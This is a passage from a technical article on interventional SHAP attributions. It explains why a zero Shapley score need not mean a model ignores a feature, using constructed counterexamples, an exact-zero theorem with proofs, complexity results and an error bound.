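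Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the standard SHAP software on eleven datasets, using logistic regression, decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers, boosted trees and a neural network for images. They explained 50 inputs per dataset, or 20 for the images, and gave both tools the same samples. They measured how closely the tools agreed on the top five features, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings.

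| Dataset | Mean agreement | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| iris (flowers) | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| adult (incomes) | 0.31–0.37 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| dna (gene sequences) | 0.17–0.43 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.0 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

The ranges cover rankings of SHAP values both with and without their signs. The paper concludes that there is essentially no correlation between the tools, which is fair for the digits, with 784 pixels, but too strong for iris, which has only four features. The experiment measures disagreement between rankings, not how often a SHAP value of zero hid a relevant feature, so it doesn't show how common the tree's problem is in practice.

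Even an exact corrected zero applies only to the input for which it was computed. It guarantees that changing the feature alone would not change that prediction (beyond the chosen tolerance, for real-valued outputs). Feature 2 of the tree has a corrected score of zero at (1, 1), but deleting it would still ruin the predictions for every input with $x_1=0$.

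## A zero at every data point: the ring and a nine-cell table

Averaging absolute scores over a dataset can expose a misleading zero at a single input, as it did for the three-bedroom houses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that this remedy can fail, using a two-feature model whose data lie on a ring. The interventional score of feature 1 is zero at every point of the ring, so its aggregate score is zero too. Yet some points that differ only in feature 1 get different predictions.

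A coarse drawing of a ring helps show how this can happen. Filled circles again mark the data, and open circles mark the rest of the extended support.

```
 x2
  7 |  ○  ○  ●  ●  ●  ○  ○
  6 |  ○  ●  ●  ●  ●  ●  ○
  5 |  ●  ●  ○  ○  ○  ●  ●
  4 |  ●  ●  ○  ○  ○  ●  ●
  3 |  ●  ●  ○  ○  ○  ●  ●
  2 |  ○  ●  ●  ●  ●  ●  ○
  1 |  ○  ○  ●  ●  ●  ○  ○
    +----------------------
       1  2  3  4  5  6  7   x1
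```

With two features, the score of feature 1 is the average of $v_1(x_1)-v_\emptyset$ and $f(x)-v_2(x_2)$. The term $v_1(x_1)$ is an average of the model's predictions along the vertical line through $x$, and $v_2(x_2)$ is an average along the horizontal line. Every such line passes through open circles, in the hole or in the corners, so the score at a data point depends partly on predictions for inputs that never occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose those predictions so that the two differences cancel everywhere on the ring. Off the ring, the scores are not all zero.

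### Finding such models with a linear program

A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknown numbers, subject to constraints on other weighted sums of them. Standard software solves such problems quickly. Linear programming works here because Shapley scores are linear in the model's predictions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues set up the program by dividing the plane into a grid and letting $f$ take one value per cell. With $n$ cells, the model is a list of $n$ numbers. Each value function is a weighted average of those numbers, with weights that depend only on the data distribution, and each score is a weighted sum of value functions. So an $n\times n$ matrix converts any list of predictions into the list of feature 1's scores.

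Requiring a score of zero in one cell gives one linear equation. The program imposes one such equation for each data cell and leaves the scores elsewhere free. It then picks two data cells that share a value of feature 2 but not of feature 1, and maximizes the difference between their predictions. If the difference is above zero, the model depends on feature 1 within the data even though the feature scores zero there. The predictions need upper and lower limits because multiplying a solution by ten gives another solution with ten times the difference.

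When many cells contain no data, there are more unknown predictions than equations, so solutions can exist. Besides the ring, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found examples on a 3×3 grid with four data cells and on a 4×4 grid with eight. The program found no examples when they required zeros on the whole extended support, as their theorem implies.

### A nine-cell example

The following invented example is small enough to check by hand. Both features take the values 1, 2 and 3. The data are the four cells marked with a filled circle, each with probability 1/4. The last column and the bottom row give the value functions.

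| | $x_2=1$ | $x_2=2$ | $x_2=3$ | $v_1(x_1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1=1$ | −1 ● | 7 | −1 | 1 |
| $x_1=2$ | 0 ● | 0 ● | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1=3$ | 1 | −7 | 1 ● | −1 |
| $v_2(x_2)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | $v_\emptyset=0$ |

Feature 1 takes its three values with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and feature 2 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Knowing only that $x_1=1$, the interventional rule averages the top row with feature 2's probabilities:

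$$v_1(1)=\tfrac12(-1)+\tfrac14(7)+\tfrac14(-1)=1.$$

The other rows give 0 and −1 in the same way. Each column averages to zero under feature 1's probabilities. For example, the first column gives $\tfrac14(-1)+\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac14(1)=0$. The average prediction over the four data cells is also zero.

| Data cell $(x_1,x_2)$ | Feature 1 revealed first | Feature 1 revealed second | Score of feature 1 |
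|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Feature 1 scores zero in all four data cells. But the model predicts −1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (2, 1), and these two cells differ only in feature 1.

The prediction in every data cell equals $x_1-2$, so feature 1 alone determines it. On the data support the model ignores feature 2, because the only two data cells that differ just in feature 2 are (2, 1) and (2, 2), and the prediction is 0 in both. Yet feature 2 has all the nonzero attributions. It scores −1 at (1, 1), 1 at (3, 3) and 0 in the other two data cells, for an aggregate score of 1/2. An analyst who dropped the feature with the lower aggregate score would therefore delete feature 1, even though feature 2 is the redundant one.

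In the five cells outside the data, feature 1 scores $\tfrac12(1+7)=4$ at (1, 2), −4 at (3, 2), and zero at the other three. An analyst who computed scores only for data points would miss both nonzero scores.

The zeros are correct values of the interventional formula. Janzing and colleagues consider predictions for unseen combinations of feature values a legitimate part of what a score measures. But the zeros then reflect the model's behaviour both on and off the data, so they are a poor guide to whether a column can be dropped.

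### How unseen combinations cancel a real effect

Take two data points, $a$ and $b$, that differ only in feature 1. They have the same $v_2$ and the same $v_\emptyset$, so subtracting their scores leaves

$$\phi_1(b)-\phi_1(a)=\tfrac12\bigl(f(b)-f(a)\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(v_1(b_1)-v_1(a_1)\bigr).$$

If both scores are zero, the two brackets must sum to zero. The first is the effect of changing feature 1 while feature 2 keeps its value in the data. The second is the average effect of the same change when feature 2 takes random values. In the table, moving from (1, 1) to (2, 1) raises the prediction by 1, while moving from the top row to the middle row lowers the row average by 1.

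The data cell (1, 1) pulls the top row's average down because it holds −1 and has half the weight. The two unseen cells in that row have to offset this, so they hold 7 and −1.

With more features, the opposing effect can be weaker. For $d$ features, the difference in the model's output between two such data points has weight $1/d$ in the difference between their scores. Comparisons in which at least one other feature takes random values have the remaining weight. If both scores are zero, these comparisons must average $-1/(d-1)$ times the output difference between the data points. With ten features, an average opposing effect one-ninth as large is enough.

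*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) isolates the influence of a single unseen region, using a model that predicts 1 inside a rectangle where no data fall and 0 everywhere else. On the data, this model behaves like one that always predicts 0. Yet feature 1 gets a positive score at data points whose $x_1$ lies within the rectangle's range, and a negative score at those whose $x_2$ does. In the nine-cell table, raising $f(1,2)$ by 1 raises feature 1's score at (1, 1) by 1/8 and lowers it at (2, 2) by 1/8. The linear program in effect solves for a set of such adjustments that cancels the scores in all the data cells at once.

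For the nine-cell example one can write down every solution. With the four data predictions fixed at −1, 0, 0 and 1, feature 1 scores zero throughout the data exactly when

$$f(1,3)=f(3,2)+6,\qquad f(2,3)=f(1,2)+f(3,2),\qquad f(3,1)=f(2,3)+1.$$

So $f(1,2)$ and $f(3,2)$ can be any numbers, and they determine the other three unseen predictions. The table uses 7 and −7. Whatever four numbers a model predicts for the data cells, some choice of the five unseen predictions gives feature 1 a score of zero in all four cells. In this example, therefore, the model's predictions on the data don't limit how misleading the zeros can be.

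Predictions at inputs outside the data can also inflate scores. Miroshnikov and colleagues consider two nearly equal features, each the sum of a shared standard normal variable and a little independent noise. If the noise has standard deviation 0.01 and the model is $f=10(x_1-x_2)$, the predictions on the data have a standard deviation of only about 0.14, because the features almost cancel. Each feature's scores have a standard deviation of about 10. Shrinking the noise and rescaling the model can make the predictions on the data as small as desired while the scores grow without limit.

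Good accuracy doesn't prevent this kind of mismatch. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that if a model matches the true function everywhere on the data but differs from it elsewhere, the two can get very different scores.

### Whether trained models come close

The ring and the table are constructed examples, not products of a training algorithm. A trained model would behave this way only if its predictions for unseen combinations of feature values offset its behaviour on the data at every data point. Training doesn't directly push a model to do that, but it also does little to control its predictions for those combinations.

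Unseen combinations are common in interventional calculations. In the nine-cell example, drawing the two features independently produces one of the five unseen cells 7/16 of the time. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with two normally distributed features and a third equal to their product. Replacing the third with a random draw almost always breaks that relation, so the model has to extrapolate.

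How badly a model extrapolates depends on what kind of model it is. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) trained three models to predict Boston house prices, in thousands of dollars, from 13 features. A linear regression with pairwise interactions fitted the test data best, explaining about 92% of the variance. It predicted a price of 6.0 for one house, but the SHAP value of the property-tax rate alone was 448. Some of the model's predictions for the recombined inputs behind that value were far outside the range of real prices, including one of −1,000. The average price is about 22.5, so the SHAP values of the other twelve features must total about −464 for the average plus all thirteen values to equal the prediction of 6.0.

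Predictions this extreme can cancel one another out, but here they made scores absurdly large. Borgonovo and colleagues report that extrapolation had little effect overall on their other two models, a neural network and a random forest. They mostly measured this effect with permutation importance, which is the increase in a model's error after shuffling one feature's column. Even for the neural network, though, the importance of a feature measuring access to highways was about 300% higher under ordinary shuffling than under shuffling that kept inputs realistic.

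The same pattern appears in their simulated data, where the outcome is a weighted sum of ten features plus noise. When the first two features have a correlation of 0.9, shuffling either one realistically should give an importance of 0.033, compared with 0.167 when they are independent. Ordinary shuffling kept the importance near 0.167 for a linear model and a neural network, and raised it above that for a random forest. These results suggest that extrapolation exaggerates a feature's importance more often than it hides it. They are only indirect evidence about Shapley scores, because with squared error this importance mostly reflects squared changes in the prediction, which cannot cancel as Shapley contributions can.

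*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) reports a trained model whose Shapley scores were wrong in a less obvious way. The data were 10,000 generated points with 20 features that normally move together. In 1% of the points, the first five features broke this pattern. An isolation forest, a set of random trees that flags points easy to separate from the rest, identified these outliers perfectly. But the interventional calculation mixes feature values from different points, which also breaks the pattern, so it created new outliers. At least one of the five responsible features was missing from the top five in a quarter of the explanations at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest.

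Another of their results is closer to the mechanism in the table. They trained a neural network to classify abalone, a kind of shellfish, as older or younger than the median age from physical measurements that are tightly correlated. They averaged each feature's contribution to the probability that the network gave the correct class. One feature had a strongly negative average, as though it made the network less accurate. Frye and colleagues attribute such negative values to recombined inputs. If these unseen combinations can reverse a feature's average contribution, they could presumably also bring it close to zero. But a signed average near zero is much easier to produce than a score of zero at every data point.

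Some trained models could not reproduce the nine-cell table. The equations above require $f(1,3)$ and $f(3,2)$ to differ by 6, so at least one of them must be 3 or more in absolute value. A regression tree or random forest predicts averages of training outcomes, so one trained on outcomes between −1 and 1 can't predict a value that large.

The usual way to grow a regression tree is to always take the split that most reduces the squared error. On the four data cells, this gives one of three sets of predictions, depending on how the software breaks ties. All three match the data exactly, and feature 1's aggregate score is 1/2, 7/16 or 5/16 rather than zero.

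Keeping predictions within the range of the data does not always rule out the problem. On the same four data cells, the model with rows (−3, 3, 3), (−2, 3, −3) and (−3, 1, 0) is a counterexample. Its predictions on the data run from −3 to 3, and its other predictions stay within that range. Feature 1 still scores zero in every data cell, although changing it from 1 to 2 at $x_2=1$ raises the prediction from −3 to −2. A tree can represent this model, but a training algorithm given only the four data cells would have no basis for assigning these values to the other five.

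In trained models, a feature often has a low aggregate score simply because the model makes little use of it. Gradient boosting, for example, builds a model from many small trees in sequence. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), it concentrates importance on an arbitrary few features in each correlated group, typically those the model picks at early splits. The other features in the group can score low because the model makes little use of them.

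These experiments don't show how rare it is for a feature to affect predictions on the data but score zero at every data point, because none of them searched for such a feature. It seems unlikely to happen by accident, since many separate cancellations would have to occur at once, but someone could build a model that does this deliberately. Kumar and colleagues cite 2020 work in which Slack and colleagues designed models so that SHAP would not reveal their use of a protected feature.

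We can check whether the model uses feature 1, without letting effects cancel, by replacing the feature at each data point with a random draw from its own values and averaging the squared change in the prediction. Borgonovo and colleagues study half of this average as a measure of importance. If the data take finitely many values and the average is zero, changing feature 1 at any data point to any other value in the data leaves the prediction unchanged, so the model ignores feature 1 on the data support. In the nine-cell table, the average squared change is 7, even though the aggregate score is zero.

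## A zero at every combination of feature values: the exact-zero theorem

The two-feature tree gives feature 1 a score of zero at (1, 1), even though feature 1 alone can change the prediction there. Feature 1's scores at all four inputs show that the tree depends on it.

| Input | Prediction | Score of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 3/2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1/2 |
| (0, 0) | −1/2 | −1/2 |

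Feature 1 has a score of zero at both inputs with $x_2=1$, but the tree's predictions there are 1 and 3/2, so the tree does depend on feature 1 at those inputs. Someone who checked only those two scores could miss the dependence, which shows up in the scores at the other two inputs. In the nine-cell table, it showed up in scores of 4 and −4 at cells that never occur in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a model depends on a feature, the feature's score is nonzero for at least one combination of feature values.

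### The theorem

Write $\mathcal{E}$ for the extended support, which contains every combination of values that each occur in the data, and let $\phi_i$ be the interventional attribution. The theorem is

$$\phi_i(x)=0\ \text{ for every } x\in\mathcal{E}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f(a)=f(b)\ \text{ for all } a,b\in\mathcal{E}\text{ that differ only in feature } i.$$

The attribution of feature $i$ is zero at every point of the extended support $\mathcal{E}$ if and only if the model ignores feature $i$ there. If the model ignores the feature on $\mathcal{E}$, the attribution is zero by the null-player property. The converse, which users of SHAP take for granted, holds when the attribution is zero at every point of $\mathcal{E}$.

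The averages inside $\phi_i$ still use the original data distribution, including its correlations. Only the set of inputs being scored is larger. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that the theorem also holds if the averages use the extended distribution instead.

If the data can produce every combination of feature values, the data support and the extended support are the same, so zeros at all data points are enough. Bhattacharjee and colleagues state this corollary for data that can fall anywhere in the input space, in which case the zeros show that the model ignores the feature everywhere. Normally distributed features meet this condition even with a correlation of 0.99, so the converse fails because of missing combinations, not correlation alone.

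Under this full-support condition, an aggregate score of exactly zero is also enough if the features take finitely many values, because every combination then has positive probability. The same holds if the model is continuous and bounded, because the scores are then continuous and can't be nonzero at just a few isolated points.

### A short proof for two features

Pick two values of feature 1. Let $g(x_2)$ be the change in the prediction when feature 1 moves from the first value to the second while feature 2 stays at $x_2$. The same move changes feature 1's score by half of $g(x_2)$ plus half of the average of $g$ over feature 2, as in the calculation for the nine-cell table. If all the scores are zero, then

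$$g(x_2)=-E[g(X_2)]\quad\text{for every } x_2.$$

The right-hand side doesn't involve $x_2$, so $g$ equals the same number $c$ everywhere. Its average is then also $c$, and $c=-c$ forces $c=0$.

In the nine-cell table, moving from the top row to the middle row changes the prediction by +1 in the first column, −7 in the second and +1 in the third, so the average change is −1. For the attributions to be zero in the data cells, the first column's change only has to be the opposite of the average. If the attributions were also zero in the unseen cells, the change would have to be +1 in every column, and then the average could not be −1.

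### Independent features

When the features are independent, the theorem can be proved for any number of them using the components $f_S$. Each component averages to zero over any one of its own features while the others stay fixed. Two different components $f_S$ and $f_T$ are therefore orthogonal, meaning that $E[f_S(X)f_T(X)]=0$, because some feature belongs to only one of the sets $S$ and $T$, and averaging the product over that feature first gives zero. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 work.

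Since $\phi_i$ is the sum of $f_S/|S|$ over the sets containing $i$, squaring it and averaging leaves no cross terms:

$$E[\phi_i(X)^2]=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{E[f_S(X)^2]}{|S|^2}.$$

If the score is zero everywhere, the left side is zero. The right side is a sum of squares, so every component containing $i$ is zero. That leaves $f$ as a sum of terms that don't involve $x_i$.

For the tree, the mean squared score of feature 1 is 1/8. The main effect, ±1/4, contributes 1/16, and the interaction, ±1/2, contributes the other 1/16. The main effect and the interaction cancel in the score at the two inputs with $x_2=1$, but their squares can't cancel in the average.

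For continuous features, the argument from squares shows only that each component is zero with probability one. Averaging shows that each is zero at every point. Averaging $\phi_i$ over all features except $i$ removes the interactions and leaves the main effect $f_i(x_i)$, which must be zero. Averaging over all features except $i$ and $j$ then leaves $f_{ij}/2$, which must also be zero. The same reasoning applies to each larger set in turn.

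The components are no longer orthogonal when features are dependent. In the model $x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$ with correlation 0.3, the main effect $x_1-0.6$ averages −0.6 instead of zero. The equal division of components among features holds for any data, but the classical orthogonal decomposition requires independence. Earlier versions of *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) did not make this distinction clear, according to a footnote in the paper. Ferrere and colleagues study a decomposition for dependent features, but its components differ from the interventional ones, and in general two of them are orthogonal only when the feature set of one contains that of the other.

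### The general proof

Bhattacharjee and colleagues handle dependent features by treating attribution as an operator, a rule that turns one function into another. For each set $S$, the value operator $v_S$ turns the model $f$ into its value function, written $v_Sf$. Let $w_S$ be the Shapley weight of $S$, and define

$$A_if=\sum_{S\not\ni i}w_S\,v_{S\cup\{i\}}f,\qquad B_if=\sum_{S\not\ni i}w_S\,v_Sf,\qquad \phi_i=A_if-B_if.$$

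Over all orders of revealing the features, $A_if$ is the average expected prediction just after feature $i$ is revealed, and $B_if$ is the average just before. For the tree they are:

| Input | $A_1f$ | $B_1f$ | Score of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

The functions that ignore feature $i$ on the extended support form a subspace, because adding two of them or multiplying one by a number gives another such function. The proof has four steps.

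1. $B_if$ always lies in this subspace, whatever $f$ is, because $B_i$ never uses the value $x_i$. In the table, $B_1f$ depends only on $x_2$.
2. $A_i$ keeps the subspace inside itself. If a function doesn't respond to feature $i$, neither do its averages.
3. $A_i$ is one-to-one, so two different functions never have the same $A_i$.
4. Suppose the score is zero everywhere. Then $A_if=B_if$, so $A_if$ ignores feature $i$. In a finite-dimensional subspace, a linear one-to-one map from the subspace to itself reaches every element. Some function $h$ that ignores feature $i$ therefore satisfies $A_ih=A_if$. By step 3, $f=h$, so $f$ ignores feature $i$.

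The third step is the hard one. In the tree, we can undo $A_1$ by hand. Averaging $A_1f$ over feature 2 gives $v_1$, and $f=2A_1f-v_1$. For $x_1=0$, the entries 1 and 0 average to 1/2, so the formula recovers the predictions 3/2 and −1/2. Undoing $A_i$ is harder with more features and correlated data.

### Why $A_i$ is invertible

The full coalition, in which all the features are known, has weight $1/d$ in $A_i$. Its value operator returns $f$ itself, so it is the identity. Every value operator is a projection, which means that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once.

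Suppose there were a coordinate system in which each value operator multiplied each coordinate by 0 or 1. Then $A_i$ would multiply every coordinate by at least $1/d$, because the identity contributes $1/d$ and the other operators have positive weights. $A_i$ would therefore map only the zero function to zero, so it would be one-to-one.

Such coordinates exist when the features are independent, because the value operators then give the same result in any order. With dependent features, the order matters. Take $f=x_1x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.3. Applying $v_1$ first averages out feature 2 alone and gives 0, which $v_\emptyset$ leaves unchanged. Applying $v_\emptyset$ first averages out both features together and gives 0.3, which $v_1$ leaves unchanged. So $v_\emptyset v_1f=0$ but $v_1v_\emptyset f=0.3$.

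The commutator $vw-wv$ measures how much the order of applying two operators $v$ and $w$ matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the Shapley Lie algebra as the smallest collection of operators that contains all the value operators and every sum, multiple and commutator of its members. They prove that this algebra is solvable, which means that if we take all the commutators of its members, then all the commutators of those, and so on, eventually only the zero operator remains.

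The commutator of $v_S$ and $v_T$ produces only functions of the features that $S$ and $T$ share. It maps any function of those features to zero, because both operators leave such a function unchanged. Each further commutator either is zero or involves fewer features, so every commutator is zero after $d+1$ rounds.

Lie's theorem then gives a single basis in which all these operators have upper triangular matrices, with only zeros below the diagonal. This is weaker than the 0-or-1 coordinate system above, but the diagonal of each value operator still contains only zeros and ones. Every diagonal entry of $A_i$ is therefore at least $1/d$, so $A_i$ is invertible because it is triangular with no zero on its diagonal.

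Lie's theorem and step 4 both need a finite-dimensional space, but functions of continuous features form an infinite-dimensional one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore fix $f$ and use only the span of the functions obtained from it by repeatedly applying value operators. Applying the same operator again later in a sequence changes nothing, and there are only $2^d$ operators, so finitely many sequences produce all these functions. Their span is finite-dimensional and contains $f$, and $A_i$ and $B_i$ map it into itself.

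### A direct argument

One can also prove the theorem without Lie theory, by extending the two-feature argument. Fix two values of feature $i$ and let $g$ be the change in the prediction between them, as a function of the other $d-1$ features. Subtracting the two scores removes $B_i$. If all scores are zero, what remains is

$$\sum_{S\not\ni i}w_S\,v_Sg=0.$$

The set of all $d-1$ other features contributes $g/d$, and every other term is a function of at most $d-2$ features. So $g$ is a sum of functions that each depend on at most $d-2$ features.

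Let $k$ be the largest number of features in any piece, and take a piece that depends on a set $T$ of $k$ features. If $S$ contains $T$, then $v_S$ leaves the piece unchanged. Otherwise it turns the piece into a function of fewer than $k$ features. The sets $S$ containing $T$ have total weight $1/(k+1)$, which is the chance that feature $i$ comes after all $k$ features of $T$ in a random order. The equation therefore becomes

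$$\frac{1}{k+1}\,(\text{sum of the pieces with } k \text{ features})+(\text{functions of fewer features})=0.$$

The sum of the $k$-feature pieces thus equals a sum of functions of fewer features, so one can rewrite $g$ without those pieces. Repeating this reduces $g$ to a constant. Because the weights add up to one, the equation implies that this constant is zero. The multipliers in these steps, $1,\tfrac12,\dots,\tfrac1d$, are the diagonal entries of $A_i$ in its triangular form.

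### Every combination, not a sample

A model can depend on a feature that has a nonzero score at very few inputs. The tree is the smallest member of a family of such models. Each model has $d$ independent features that each equal 0 or 1 with equal probability. Raising feature 1 from 0 to 1 changes the prediction by $(d+1)/2$ when all the other features are 0, by −1/2 when exactly one of them is 1, and not at all otherwise. Feature 1 then scores 1/2 and −1/2 at the two inputs where all the other features are 0, and zero at every other input.

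With 20 features there are 1,048,576 inputs. Changing feature 1 changes the prediction at 40 of them, but feature 1 has a nonzero score at only 2. A random sample of 1,000 inputs would miss both about 99.8% of the time. Running the model on the same sample with feature 1 changed wouldn't help much, since about 96% of samples contain none of the 40.

Two is also the minimum for data of this kind. If two inputs differ only in feature 1, their scores for feature 1 add up to zero, so nonzero scores come in pairs.

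### The other conditions

The theorem applies only when the zeros are exact, which rounding in software can obscure. Contributions that cancel exactly can produce a computed score like $10^{-17}$, and a small nonzero score can appear as 0.00 in a report.

The theorem also requires the averages that define the scores to exist. Bhattacharjee and colleagues state it for any measurable function, which covers practically any function one could write down, but some of these functions have no interventional scores. Suppose two features are always equal and follow a standard normal distribution, and let $f=\exp((x_1-x_2)^2)$. The prediction is 1 at every data point, but the interventional rule pairs $x_1$ with independent draws of feature 2, and the average of $f$ over those draws is infinite. The averages always exist if predictions are bounded, as they are for trees and classifiers that output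 probabilities, or if the features take finitely many values.

The proof relies on the interventional version. It fails at step 2 for the conditional version, because knowing $x_i$ changes the distribution of the features correlated with it. The baseline version needs a separate analysis.

The theorem doesn't cover values outside the extended support, such as six bedrooms in the house data. But the proof works on any complete grid that includes the values in the data, so one can widen the check to cover more values. If the model adds 100 to the price at six bedrooms, every six-bedroom house gets an attribution of 100 for its bedrooms, and computing that one extra column of scores would reveal the rule.

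### How many combinations there are

If feature $j$ takes $m_j$ different values in the data, the extended support contains $m_1m_2\cdots m_d$ combinations.

| Data | Combinations in the data | Combinations in the extended support |
|---|---|---|
| House example | 13 | 25 |
| 20 binary features, 1,000 rows | at most 1,000 | up to 1,048,576 |
| 10 features with 10 values each, 1,000 rows | at most 1,000 | 10 billion |
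| 10 features, 1,000 rows, no repeated values | 1,000 | $10^{30}$ |

The last row is typical of continuous measurements, for which a full check is out of the question.

Even when a full check is feasible, computing scores is a slow way to do it. With 20 binary features, the Shapley formula for one score has $2^{19}=524{,}288$ contributions. Covering all the inputs takes about 550 billion, each involving averages over the data. Running the model once on each of the 1,048,576 inputs and comparing the outputs for inputs that differ only in feature $i$ answers the same question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for eliminating features. They offer the theorem to show people who already use SHAP this way which scores would justify removing a feature.

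### The cost of one exact score

Some models allow much faster methods than summing over all the sets. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains how the TreeSHAP algorithm avoids the exponential sum. Attributions are linear in the model, so the scores for a forest are averages of the scores for its trees, and the algorithm can handle one tree at a time. Each set of features defines a mixture that takes those features from the input $x$ and the rest from a data point $z$. The mixture reaches a given leaf only if certain features come from $x$ and certain others from $z$. The total Shapley weight of the sets that meet this condition depends only on how many features must come from $x$ and how many from $z$, so the algorithm can work through the leaves instead of the sets.

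Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, classify models by whether exact scores can be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Interventional scores can be for linear regression, decision trees, and ensembles that add or average the outputs of trees, given independent features, a finite dataset, or a broad class of distributions called hidden Markov models. For ensembles in which trees vote on a class, and for several kinds of neural network, computing exact scores is NP-hard or worse in many of the same settings, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP.

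Conditional scores can be even harder to compute. Marzouk and colleagues list them as NP-hard for a single decision tree when the distribution is a finite dataset. For independent features, *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that computing either version is exactly as hard as computing the model's average prediction, which is intractable even for logistic regression.

For some models, even deciding whether a score is zero is hard. Marzouk and colleagues show this by building a recurrent neural network whose predictions reproduce a weighted vote, where each voter has a certain number of votes and a motion passes if it reaches a quota. A feature's score is positive exactly when the corresponding voter can change the outcome, and deciding whether a voter can do that is a known hard problem. An extra voter never turns a win into a loss, so no contributions cancel in this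 construction, and the difficulty is in finding out whether any of them is nonzero.

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) gives the first method that computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a neural network's interventional scores and narrows them to the exact value. The algorithm starts with all the sets of other features in one group and bounds the feature's contribution over that group. It then splits the group by whether the sets contain a chosen feature, bounds each half, and keeps splitting. Weighting each group's bounds by its Shapley weight and adding them up gives bounds on the score. A linear model needs no splitting, but in the worst case the running time is exponential in the number of features.

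These bounds are more useful for proving dependence than for ruling it out. If the interval excludes zero, the model must depend on the feature somewhere on the extended support. An interval that contains zero is inconclusive, and even an exact zero covers only one of the many inputs at which the theorem requires a zero.

### Checking the model directly

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) study the computational complexity of checking directly whether a classifier with binary features ignores one of them on every input. For decision trees, this takes polynomial time. One can check, for each pair of leaves with different predictions, whether two inputs that differ only in feature $i$ could reach them. In the two-feature tree, (0, 0) and (1, 0) reach leaves that predict −1/2 and 1, so the tree doesn't ignore feature 1.

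For neural networks the same question is coNP-complete, which means that a counterexample is easy to verify but no polynomial-time method can decide every case unless P = NP. Bassan and colleagues prove that this is true even of perceptrons, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. A perceptron can ignore a feature that has a nonzero weight. For example, a perceptron that outputs 1 when $4x_1+4x_2+x_3\ge4$ ignores feature 3, because adding 1 never carries the sum across the threshold. With many features, finding out whether a small weight can change the output means searching through the sums of the other weights.

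*Additive Models Explained* (2025) reports similar variation among models that add up one function per feature. The computation needed to check for redundant features depends on the kinds of input and function. The computation needed for SHAP also depends on whether the model outputs the sum itself or a class.

A less demanding check covers only the inputs in a dataset. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) shows that one can test redundancy relative to a finite dataset by going through pairs of data points, which takes polynomial time for both trees and neural networks. With 1,000 data points there are about a million pairs. Checking them is feasible even when the extended support has $10^{30}$ combinations, but it doesn't establish redundancy across all of those combinations.

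For models that add up trees, the average squared change that exposed the nine-cell model can cover the entire extended support. Let $X$ be a draw from the extended distribution and $X'$ the same input with feature $i$ redrawn. Then

$$E\bigl[(f(X)-f(X'))^2\bigr]=2E[f(X)^2]-2E[f(X)f(X')].$$

Each leaf corresponds to a range of values for each feature, so both terms on the right are sums over pairs of leaves. Because the features are independent under the extended distribution, the probability for each pair is a product of one-feature probabilities, which can be computed directly from the data. An ensemble with 100 trees and 32 leaves per tree has about ten million pairs, however many combinations of feature values there are.

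As before, an average of zero is conclusive if the data take finitely many values, as any dataset does, but it now shows that the model ignores the feature on the whole extended support. For the two-feature tree, the average is 5/8. A strict certificate still requires exact arithmetic because of rounding, but it doesn't require computing any Shapley values.

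## A small average score: error bounds and shuffled columns

Analysts who discard features rarely see a score of exactly zero. More often a feature has a low aggregate score, such as 0.003 for a model whose predictions lie between 0 and 1, and the analyst wants to know how much the predictions would change without it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a bound for this case. The bound uses the extended distribution both to fill in the unknown features and to choose the inputs over which the scores are averaged.

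Write $E_*$ for an average over the extended distribution and $\phi_i^*$ for the interventional attribution computed with it. If every prediction lies between 0 and 1 and

$$E_*|\phi_i^*(X)|\le\varepsilon,$$

then some function $g$ that ignores feature $i$ on the extended support satisfies

$$E_*\bigl[(f(X)-g(X))^2\bigr]\le d^2\varepsilon.$$

If the predictions span a range of width $R$ instead of 1, the bound becomes $d^2\varepsilon R$. The theorem shows only that $g$ exists. Deleting the column and retraining produces a new model, which the theorem doesn't cover.

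### Why a small score limits the error

The proof reuses the operators $A_i$ and $B_i$ from the exact-zero theorem, with all averages now over the extended distribution. The attribution is $A_if-B_if$, and $B_if$ ignores feature $i$. Undoing $A_i$ turns $B_if$ into another function that ignores feature $i$, and this function is $g$. Then

$$f-g=A_i^{-1}(A_if-B_if)=A_i^{-1}\phi_i^*,$$

so the remaining question is how much undoing $A_i$ can magnify the attribution.

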